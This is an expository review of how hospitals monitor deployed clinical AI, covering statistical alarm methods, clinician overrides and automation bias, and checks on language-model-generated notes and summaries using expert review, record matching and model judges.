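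Gomon and colleagues describe a similar problem with funnel plots, which compare hospitals' results over a fixed period with the range expected by chance. Auditors often produce these plots repeatedly for overlapping periods, which increases false alarms. Good results from earlier years can also hide a recent decline. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, warn that combining data over time can delay detection. In their simulations, the risk-adjusted cumulative sum performed much better than another common chart that is updated after each case.

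Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. In many clinical trials, researchers plan a few interim analyses and require stronger evidence at each than they would for a single test. A newer method uses e-values, which allow any number of looks.

An e-value works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and each patient's outcome multiplies the stake by the ratio from the cumulative sum chart. With p = 0.1 and R = 2, a deterioration multiplies it by 1.82 and any other outcome by 0.91. If the predictions are right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.82 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. A hospital that raises an alarm at $20 can therefore check after every patient indefinitely, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

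The cumulative sum chart lacks that guarantee because each reset gives the gambler a new dollar, so the chart will eventually raise a false alarm. But without resets, the gambler's stake usually shrinks while the model is stable, leaving almost nothing to bet when a change occurs.

Farran's method deals with this by dividing the original dollar among bets that start at different times, with tiny shares for the later ones. A bet that starts at the 1,000th prediction would have to multiply its share by about 20 million to raise an alarm by itself. On artificial data, the method's detection rates were competitive with those of the best alternatives, but it took much longer to detect changes that affected only some kinds of input.

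E-values also make it easier to combine multiple checks. According to *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even when the checks are related. A hospital could average the e-values from the 30 checks on one model and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. The drawback is that averaging dilutes a strong signal from a single check. If the other 29 stay at 1, that check has to reach 571 to raise the alarm.

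E-values generally need more data than a test with a few planned looks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the difference depends on how often researchers look at the data, and that under continuous monitoring e-values need less. So e-values make most sense for a model whose outcomes arrive continuously, while a quarterly review could use a planned series of ordinary tests with stricter thresholds.

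The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data may violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes sequential detectors that raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, whatever the threshold. Switching detectors didn't help because they all shared the assumptions that the data violated. Most of the harm came from the system's automatic response to the alarms. The study recommends reporting how many alarms a method raises on clean data alongside any claim about its guarantee. For a hospital, this means running the method on data from a period that staff have already checked for faults, and having a person investigate alarms before anything retrains the model.

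### Testing the data and the performance separately

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate questions, each with its own test. The first test asks whether the data before and after deployment come from the same distribution, using drift measures such as maximum mean discrepancy. The second asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount:

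M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the largest drop the hospital considers clinically acceptable. Dolin and colleagues also describe a version without M₀ that tests whether M₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum.

In one scheme, a significant change in the data triggers a test of the model's performance. If performance has fallen too far, the hospital identifies the patients affected, collects more labels for them and recalibrates the model. Testing performance first keeps a harmless shift from triggering retraining. The hospital must also state how much decline it will tolerate.

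Dolin and colleagues prefer this approach to three alternatives. Models that update themselves continually need frequent labels and are hard to audit. Bayesian methods for finding change points need reliable prior probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods, which include Farran's, assume that the order of observations doesn't matter. Dolin and colleagues consider this assumption fragile in healthcare because patients' data are related over time and within sites.

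Dolin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own tests, which assume that observations within each period are independent. A deterioration model may score the same patient every hour, and 24 scores from one patient contain much less information than one score from each of 24 patients. A test that treats the two as equivalent will raise too many false alarms. The hospital can avoid this by using one score per admission or by resampling whole patients when it calculates the limits.

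Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose clinicians decide that the deterioration model's positive predictive value must not fall below 25%. If it has fallen from 30% to 20%, and treatment hasn't affected the labels, the hospital needs about 440 flagged patients, or 23 weeks of data, for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting that the value is below 25%. If it has fallen to 15%, about 100 patients are enough, which takes just over five weeks. Detection is harder when labels cost money or arrive late, or when the hospital splits the results by patient group. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing which cases to label so that each label provides more information.

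The test also assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a small hospital with few labels may never get a significant result, however bad its model is. A non-significant result therefore can't demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as a way to do so. To demonstrate it, the hospital would have to reverse the test and require evidence that performance is above the minimum.

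A hospital also cannot wait for the inputs to shift before it tests performance, because pure concept drift does not change the inputs. Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for concept drift, but it needs labels too.

### Statistical and clinical significance

A change is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and clinically significant if it matters to patients. As with the KS test, a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large system, while a dangerous difference may not reach statistical significance with only a few dozen patients.

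*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. The group concluded that large changes in performance may not matter clinically, while small ones can have disproportionately large effects. The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact.

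Some measures of a change's size are closer to patient care than others. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest counting the patients whose care would change because of the altered predictions. That count can be high even when AUROC is stable. They cite de Vries and colleagues' study of an AI system for breast cancer screening, in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the share of women recalled for further tests, even though the AI model hadn't changed.

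The direction of the change matters too. Lower sensitivity leads to missed diagnoses, and lower specificity leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety. Rotalinti and colleagues argue that a screening system may tolerate more false positives, whereas a diagnostic or triage system needs a stricter threshold because even a small increase in false negatives can be dangerous. They also recommend investigating unexpected improvements. An apparent improvement might come from a change in how staff record the outcome.

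Statistical evidence still matters when the possible harm is serious, because a hospital that reacts to every worrying number will spend much of its time investigating chance variation. A sensible rule is to raise an alarm when there is reasonable evidence of a change large enough to matter, and to require less evidence when the possible harm is greater.

### Harm, reversibility and the number of patients

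Published research gives hospitals little help in choosing a threshold. Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources up to late 2023 that described methods for monitoring clinical AI. Only nine reported any test or implementation of the method in clinical practice, and few gave reasons for their choice of method. The single guideline they found offered limited advice on measures and statistics. Feng and colleagues recommend capping the false alarm rate and then choosing the method that detects important changes fastest, with help from a statistician, although a statistician can't decide how many false alarms are worth accepting for faster detection.

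Deciding when to raise an alarm is partly a clinical decision, as the chart of unflagged patients shows. Raising the chart's limit by one point cuts false alarms by nearly two-thirds. But if the model begins to catch half as many cases, the higher limit delays the alarm by about five more days, and in that time two more patients deteriorate without a clinical alert. Engineers can estimate how much work each false alarm causes, but clinicians can better judge what would happen to those two patients. Nurses who check everyone every four hours may notice the deterioration soon enough, but the delay could be fatal on a ward that relies on the model to decide whom to check.

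The alarm threshold should also depend on whether the harm can be reversed. When a model wrongly predicts that a patient will attend an appointment, the clinic can usually book another one. A missed brain bleed may cause permanent damage, so the bleed detector should have a lower alarm threshold even if both models make the same number of errors. The number of patients also matters, because a fault that harms one patient in 1,000 harms about one a year in a clinic with 20 patients a week and about one a day in a health system with 1,000 patients a day.

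Clinicians should also choose the odds multiplier R. Steiner and colleagues compare it to the smallest effect that would matter in a clinical trial. Gomon and colleagues note that analysts often set it to 2 without a practical reason and an unsuitable value can delay detection. For the deterioration model, the hospital could ask nurses and doctors how many extra missed patients a month would change how they use it, then convert the answer into R.

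Some models need more monitoring than others. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) points out that linking a model's predictions to patients' later outcomes takes a lot of resources. The hospital with 600 weekly checks could concentrate that work on its sepsis and deterioration models, set sensitive thresholds for them, and review its appointment model once a month.

The threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. Checking a laboratory feed takes an hour and harms nobody, so a low threshold is reasonable. Switching off a useful model withdraws clinical alerts from patients who need them, so a false alarm could cause the harm that monitoring is meant to prevent. Rotalinti and colleagues describe separate warning and action thresholds for this reason. At the warning threshold, the technical owner could check the data and the clinical owner could review recent cases. They would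 consider restricting or suspending the model only at the action threshold, unless the first investigation had found a dangerous fault.

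## Clinicians' agreement, overrides and complaints as warning signs

A nurse at the bedside can see that a deterioration model's score makes no sense even when the model's weekly counts look normal. *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Siontis, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that physicians can notice failures specific to a patient or setting that automated monitoring misses. The article is a commentary without measurements, but research on older alert software gives the idea some support.

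### What override comments can reveal

Many record systems show rule-based alerts when a patient's data meet fixed conditions. A clinician who overrides one can often type a reason. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) studied these comments at Partners HealthCare in Boston. Of 282 rules that had triggered alerts, 120 had at least ten comments. They checked samples of the comments against patients' records and the rules' logic, and found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 ignored important clinical information.

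One rule warned of low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the potassium field contained a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and clinicians complained that their patients had normal results. After the team corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

A rule that has been broken since launch may fire at a steady rate, so a control chart has no change to detect. Comments can still expose the fault if somebody reads them. Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often their alerts drew a comment, but this was slightly worse than chance at finding faulty rules. They then ranked the rules by the share of comments whose words and punctuation suggested annoyance. Of the top 20, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected in a random order.

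Clinicians' comments about a risk model are harder to check than comments about a rule-based alert. An investigator can test whether an alert followed its rule, but a predicted risk of 34% isn't wrong just because the patient stayed well. A comment such as "this lactate is from yesterday" is more useful than "wrong again" because an engineer can check the date in the log.

Some hospitals get few usable override comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that users at two Saudi hospitals typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of about 4.2 million overrides, and that 68% of those entries were meaningless characters. Override comments also don't cover patients the model missed, because clinicians had no alert to override.

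### Why overrides rise

Suppose nurses usually dismiss six of the 19 clinical alerts that the hypothetical deterioration model sends each week, and now they dismiss 12. The model may be producing more false positives, or the ward may be short of staff.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rise at Mayo Clinic. A rule-based alert told staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no logical errors or recent changes in the alert. Interviews with clinicians and managers showed that Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time, that many of the site's nurses were new, and that nurses felt checking isolation precautions was the infection control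 team's job. The investigators recommended sending the alert only to that team.

An override can also be part of good care. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Counting every override as a disagreement would greatly overstate how often users disagreed with the alert.

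Comparing overrides across wards and alert types can narrow down the cause of a rise. If overrides rise for every kind of alert on one ward, workload or staffing is a likely explanation. If they rise on every ward but only for the deterioration model, the model should be investigated. The hospital can also check what happened to the patients whose alerts nurses dismissed. Few of these patients should deteriorate if the nurses are correctly dismissing extra false positives, but more will if the nurses are too busy to judge each case.

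### Agreement and automation bias

When clinicians agree with a model more often, they may have learned that it is reliable. They may also have developed automation bias and be checking its answers less carefully.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results don't measure how often automation bias causes errors in practice.

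The cause of agreement is harder to establish in live use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed stayed stable. The drop in rejections is consistent with the radiologists learning when to trust the AI, but also with their becoming less willing to challenge it.

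High overall agreement can also hide missed diagnoses. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that an AI tool at Northwell Health agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. According to a summary by RT Medical, the tool's sensitivity was only 85%, and an expert panel sided with the radiologist in 89% of disagreements. Most scans show no embolism, so a tool can miss about one embolism in seven and still agree with radiologists nearly all the time. A hospital should report agreement separately for positive and negative results.

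Asking clinicians how much they trust a model also doesn't reliably show whether they will reject its mistakes. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### The FAMOS study

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested whether one platform could monitor a model's inputs, its outputs and clinicians' agreement with it. Researchers installed the platform at two NHS trusts and ran old chest X-rays through two commercial AI products, 898 images at site 1 and 564 at site 2. Results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived.

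To monitor inputs, the software converted each X-ray into a list of numbers and measured its distance from the average image. At site 1, it classified 78 images as outliers. The researchers had set the threshold to flag just under a tenth of the images, so that count doesn't show that anything had changed. The images themselves are more informative. The researchers attribute 90% of the outliers to real image quality issues. They list poor positioning in 43 of 66 images, implants or medical devices in 16 and artefacts in 12, with some images in more than one category. They don't explain why this breakdown covers 66 images instead of 78.

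To monitor outputs, they used risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts to check whether each product was reporting a finding more or less often than expected for patients' age and sex. Most findings were stable at site 1, but there were four signals:

- The first product reported diffuse upper airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the upper lungs) more often than expected.
- It reported calcification of the aortic arch less often than expected.
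- It also reported an unfolded aorta less often than expected.
- The second product reported masses in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, more often than expected.

Neither vendor updated its product during the study. Each finding had one chart for increases and one for decreases. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts. If the two products had reported 40 findings between them, chance alone would have produced about four signals from the 80 charts. The signals might also reflect differences between patients other than age and sex.

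The researchers lost the equivalent data from site 2 because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and they tried to extract it after that.

Four readers at each site, two for each product, reviewed X-rays to monitor agreement with the AI. Each reader reviewed 18 X-rays per session in ten sessions over three months. Readers had to accept or reject the AI's result as a whole, so accepting it meant agreeing with every finding.

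| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experienced reporting radiographers | Senior radiology registrars |
| Working conditions | Dedicated sessions | Alongside clinical and on-call duties |
| Range of agreement rates | 44% to 89% | 56% to 100% |
| Change in log-odds of agreement per session | −0.010 (P = 0.721) | 0.074 (P = 0.020) |
| Readers who crossed control limits | None | None |

At site 2, the coefficient of 0.074 means the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session. For a typical reader, agreement would have risen from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. But one reader's agreement rose towards the upper control limit, while another's fell over time. The regression fitted the same trend to all four readers, so it probably overstates the certainty of the average rise.

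The abstract describes the rise as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but the study can't show this because nobody established which AI results were correct. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 X-rays. Better judgement and automation bias could then produce the same rise:

| | Correct results accepted (of 80) | Wrong results accepted (of 20) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sessions | 65 | 6 | 71% |
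| Later, with better judgement | 79 | 4 | 83% |
| Later, with automation bias | 67 | 16 | 83% |

Telling them apart requires an independent check of the accepted results. The researchers acknowledge this in the main text and treat rising agreement as a reason to investigate. They didn't control for the difficulty of the X-rays, which may also have differed between sessions.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI output. That might help explain the difference between the sites, but so might workload, and four readers per site are too few to separate the two effects.

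The study shows that the platform can run in a hospital and produce these signals. The readers' decisions didn't affect patients, and the researchers didn't test whether acting on the signals would improve care. At least one author is affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, so an independent evaluation in live use would be especially valuable.

### How radiologists monitor AI in practice

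For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten weren't monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early validation stage. The most common method was to compare AI results with radiology reports by hand. Only one interviewee described using software to read the reports.

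Some departments let radiologists flag odd cases by saving them to a separate worklist or scanning a QR code that opens a form. Interviewees said it was hard to find time, and one had done the work without pay. The researchers chose radiologists with experience of or interest in AI, so monitoring may be even less common elsewhere.

Several interviewees were sceptical of buttons for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One pointed out that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose radiologists agree with the AI on 950 of 1,000 scans, and click the button for 10% of the agreements and 60% of the disagreements. They will record 95 agreements and 30 disagreements, so the recorded agreement rate will be 76% when the true rate is 95%. If they later click for only 5% of the agreements, the recorded rate will fall to about 61%, although neither the AI nor their opinion of it has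 changed.

*How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, Balci's post on the blog of deepc, a company that sells monitoring software, gives another example. A team led by the radiologist Geraldine Dean examined cases where radiologists and the AI were known to agree every time, but the button responses showed only 70% agreement. Selective clicking on errors can't explain that gap, because there were no disagreements to click on. In another of the team's studies, a language model compared AI results with radiologists' reports on 1,000 scans, and its figures were closer to an expert reference than the button's.

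Radiologists may also hesitate to disagree on the record. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that some attendees at a European Congress of Radiology session worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, told the session that consistent disagreement across a department suggests a problem with the AI, while a single outlier may suggest a problem with the radiologist. That is a reasonable starting point, but the outlier could also be the only person who reads scans from a new machine, and the AI could be making errors on those scans.

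*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, recommends tracking disagreement and gives a hypothetical example in which disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The department could then review the affected cases and monitor new ones more closely. If each audit covered 100 cases, the rise would be from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be chance, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if each covered 1,000.

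### Turning separate complaints into a pattern

Each member of staff may see a rare failure only once. At Mayo, the cause of the artery algorithm's failures became clear only when Cook and colleagues examined the tickets together. To group complaints, a hospital needs the model version, time, location and type of error for each one, and a link to the logged prediction. A language model could help sort the free text. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using one to summarise override comments.

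Suppose the deterioration model relies heavily on pulse, which a pacemaker can keep steady while a patient gets worse. Each year, 390 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the model misses 90 of them. Twelve of the 390 have pacemakers, and the model misses ten of those 12. Nurses report 12 of the 90 misses. Three of these reports, each from a different nurse, are about patients with pacemakers.

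Only 3% of deteriorating patients have pacemakers, so three or more of 12 reports would involve such patients by chance about one time in 200. But if the hospital sorted the complaints by 50 characteristics, a coincidence like that would turn up about one time in five. The reports are therefore a reason to check the log, where the hospital can find every patient with a pacemaker and discover that the model missed ten of the 12 who deteriorated.

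The hospital would also be unlikely to receive those three reports. If nurses report 12 of every 90 misses, the chance of at least three reports about the ten patients with pacemakers is about 13%. If they reported half of all misses, it would be about 95%.

Pooling reports across hospitals would help unless the same groups of staff stay silent everywhere. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity incidents at one centre, found that culture and staff's sense of personal risk shape what they report, and warns that using AI to analyse the reports amplifies their omissions. If night staff rarely file reports, a fault that occurs mainly at night will look rare however well the software groups the reports.

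Staff also need to know what to report. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the field first had to define an "AI adverse event". The Royal College of Radiologists now tells departments to report any event that injured or nearly injured someone, or that affected the diagnosis or treatment they could receive. Near misses can expose a fault before it harms anyone.

Another interviewee found that colleagues stopped giving feedback when they heard nothing back. At Mayo, whoever files a ticket gets a message when the team has resolved the problem. Without such replies, complaints may decline because staff have given up, and the hospital could mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

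## Monitoring systems that write clinical text

When a large language model drafts a note or summarises a patient's record, the hospital has no single correct answer to use as a label, because two good doctors would summarise the same patient differently. For a deterioration model, which produces a number, the hospital usually learns within days whether the patient deteriorated and can use that as the label.

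The errors also take more forms. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot of an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Of 356 notes, 18% had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the source. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. Omissions are especially hard to notice because everything in the note can be accurate.

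One model may also do thousands of different jobs. At Duke Health, a system called Scout answers questions about a patient's record and drafts text from it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 requests in 11 months, with 46,485 different instructions.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals don't always know when a supplier has updated a model. A test for data drift in the inputs wouldn't detect the update, because the patients and their records would be the same as before.

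IHI describes best practice for monitoring generated text as still taking shape. Hospitals have five main signals:

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' edits and ratings | The draft, the signed version and any rating | Share of text changed, share of drafts accepted | An unnoticed error produces no edit |
| Sampled expert review | A random sample of texts with their sources | Error rates by type and severity | Slow, and experts disagree |
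| Check against the record | Each statement and the matching parts of the record | Number of unsupported statements | Misses omissions |
| Fixed test cases | Saved records and instructions with approved answers | A list of cases that now fail | Covers only problems someone foresaw |
| Model judge | The text, its source and a scoring guide | A score, a preferred version or a pass/fail verdict | Has blind spots and biases of its own |

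### Edits, ratings and expert review

Clinicians in the scribe pilot changed a median of 9% of each note's text. The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. In a 500-word note, 9% is 45 words, all of which could be changes of style. Changing "no penicillin allergy" to "penicillin allergy" removes one word and could save a life. A hospital would learn more by counting changes to drugs, doses, allergies and negations separately. A drop in edits may reflect better drafts or automation bias.

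Few clinicians give feedback on the text these systems write. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record, and roughly 5% of users give feedback, according to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot) reports that feedback on a similar hospital assistant declined after the pilot.

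Expert reviewers can find errors that users miss. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke who were testing an instruction for drafting discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. They caught it before the task went into clinical use.

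This kind of review is slow. Physicians took about ten minutes to score each summary in the work behind *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025). At that speed, reviewing 50 notes a month would take about eight hours. If 5.3% of notes contain a potentially serious error, reviewers would expect to find two or three among those 50. If the rate doubled, they would still find three or fewer in about one month out of five.

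Reviewers also disagree with each other. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, say that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. If a hospital changes its reviewers, ratings could therefore fall because the new reviewers are stricter, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that the model has become worse.

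### Checking summaries against the record at Stanford

ChatEHR is one of the few deployed systems with published error rates. Its monitoring software cuts each summary into short overlapping pieces and finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. A second language model then checks whether those passages support every clinical fact in the piece. It labels unsupported statements as inaccuracies if they contradict the record and as hallucinations if nothing in the record corresponds to them.

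In 719 summaries from September to December 2025, Shah and colleagues found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half the summaries had at least two unsupported statements. Even so, 72.6% of users' ratings of patient-history summaries were positive, so a positive rating is weak evidence of accuracy.

The averages in a pilot that July were 0.74 and 1.75. The small improvement may not mean much, because Stanford had since opened the system to about 7,000 clinicians, who may have asked for different things. Most errors in the pilot were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or misunderstandings of the care plan.

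The check can also be too strict. Suppose the record lists metformin and high blood sugar, and the summary says the patient has diabetes. Many doctors would accept that, but Stanford instructs the checking model to reject any fact that requires outside knowledge to infer. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict checks wrongly treat medical inference as fabrication. A true statement can also look unsupported if the software fails to find the right passage. Clinicians therefore need to read some of the rejected statements before the hospital treats the count as an error rate.

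### Fixed test cases and supplier updates

Stanford also runs seven automations, which apply a fixed instruction to many records, for example to find patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each new automation, the team saves a set of test records with answers approved by clinicians. It reruns the automation on these records whenever a supplier updates or retires the model. Because suppliers sometimes update models without notice, a hospital should also run its test cases on a schedule.

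In May 2026, a test at Duke exposed a rare fault in which the component that searches the record failed partway through, and Scout could then answer without evidence. Engineers moved the evidence check to just before the final answer, and two tests now check before every deployment that Scout can't answer without evidence.

Test cases are much better at catching the return of a known fault than at finding a new one. If an update introduces an error that affects 1% of requests, a set of 100 typical cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The model may also answer the same question differently on different days, so a single new failure doesn't prove that the update caused it. Running each case several times before and after the update would help show whether it did.

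Measurements of how a supplier's update affects a clinical system are hard to find, but research on instructions shows why updates are risky. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) had six models look for errors in German patient letters. Adding worked examples to the instruction raised one model's detection rate by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8. If a hospital keeps its instructions when the supplier replaces the model, performance could therefore rise or fall sharply.

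### How well model judges agree with clinicians

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's text. Its main advantage over physician review is cost. The best judge that Croxford and colleagues tested took 22 seconds and about five cents per summary. Scoring 10,000 summaries a month would cost about $500, whereas physicians would need nearly 1,700 hours to do the same work.

That judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (1 is perfect agreement) with those of seven physicians, but the test set had only 40 summaries. On a second summarising task, the correlation was 0.710.

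Agreement can be higher when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an LLM judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.852.

Judges agree with clinicians less on completeness than on accuracy. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge and a senior ophthalmologist rated answers about eye problems, with a kappa of 0.788 for accuracy but only 0.436 for completeness. This is partly because completeness is a matter of opinion. The ophthalmologist and a junior colleague reached a kappa of only 0.572 when they both rated it.

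In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) created errors in complete notes by removing, adding or altering a fact, so opinion can't explain the results. Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the original and flawed notes. Counting ties as half, they scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

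The judge did better when it listed the facts in the consultation and looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes and 180 have an omission, as in the pilot. At those rates, the judge would flag about 66 of the 180 and miss the other 114. It would also flag about 51 complete notes. Results may differ on real notes, since the thresholds set on the test notes didn't carry over to them. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs model judges in production.

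*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in judges of chatbot answers to patients. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. When judge and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

Adding judges doesn't reliably help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and combining them didn't make the verdicts more valid. Croxford and colleagues' best group of judges agreed with physicians less than their best single judge did.

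Pakull and colleagues examined what would change if a hospital replaced its experts with a well-performing judge for each task. They found that 57.2% of the ratings changed and that the judge picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. The judge missed 10% of the major and critical errors, although the sample was small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Experts preferred discharge summaries written by people 84.6% of the time, while the judge chose them only 66.3% of the time.

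Many of the judges in these studies were small, older or freely downloadable models, so newer ones may do better. A hospital would still need to test its judge against its own clinicians, and again after each update, because the judge is also a language model that a supplier can change. Duke uses a judge only as a first screen, and a person confirms each finding.

### Capability-based monitoring

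Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals can't monitor hundreds of language-model tasks one by one. They propose monitoring general capabilities instead, such as summarising, translating, extracting data and clinical reasoning. A hospital would label each task with the capabilities it uses and pool the results. Automated checks would run often, and people would review the cases they flagged. Very high-risk uses would keep their own monitoring.

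Their hypothetical example involves three tasks that rely on summarising: hospital course summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions for patients. Each type of document occasionally leaves something out. It becomes clear only when the reports are pooled that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and one change to how the software prepares the input fixes the problem in all three.

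Pooling reports across tasks helps distinguish a shared fault from chance. Suppose each of three tasks normally gets two reports of missing information a month, and a shared fault raises that to four. With no fault, a single task would still get four or more reports about one month in seven, but the three together would get 12 or more only about one month in 50.

But pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose three tasks each average two reports a month, and one of them rises to six while the others stay at two. Chance alone would produce six or more reports in that task about one month in 60, but it would produce a pooled total of ten or more about one month in 12.

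The proposal therefore depends on whether tasks tend to fail together. Kellogg and colleagues offer no data on this, and other evidence is indirect. The dose error at Duke came from a tendency of the model that could affect any task involving medication. The team fixed the discharge task and then added the rule to Scout's instructions for every request, but Yeh and colleagues don't say how often the error had occurred in other tasks. The judges provide better support, since they had trouble with omissions in both clinical notes and answers to patients.

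Other results suggest the opposite. In Stanford's 2024 pilots of two summarising tasks, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. The pilots were small and used different data and instructions, so the model may not explain the gap. Still, the clinic's results would have been a poor guide to the quality of the nurses' summaries. Pakull and colleagues also found that one judge overrated the usefulness of summaries of clinical reports and underrated that of nursing summaries.

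A direct test would track the error rates of many tasks through several updates to see whether they rise together. Until someone does this, it makes sense to test the other tasks when one fails, but good results on one task are poor evidence that the others are safe. Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping example inputs for every task, which would let a hospital check whether a fault affects several tasks before it applies the same fix to all of them.

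### Combining benchmarks, automated raters and experts

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, propose basing evaluation on what a user is trying to do, such as a clinician drafting a discharge summary. They would use three methods to assess whether the result is accurate, safe and useful. Benchmarks are standard questions with known answers. They are cheap to run but miss the complexity of real care and may have appeared in the model's training data. Model judges, which the paper calls automated raters, score longer answers. Experts review difficult cases and try to provoke dangerous responses. Developers and hospitals would use all three methods from the model's development through its use with patients.

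Like Kellogg and colleagues' article, this is a proposal without results. The two proposals are compatible because one covers which results to pool and the other covers how to obtain them. Because the Stanford pilots turned out so differently, it makes sense to measure quality separately for each use and pool error reports to look for shared faults.

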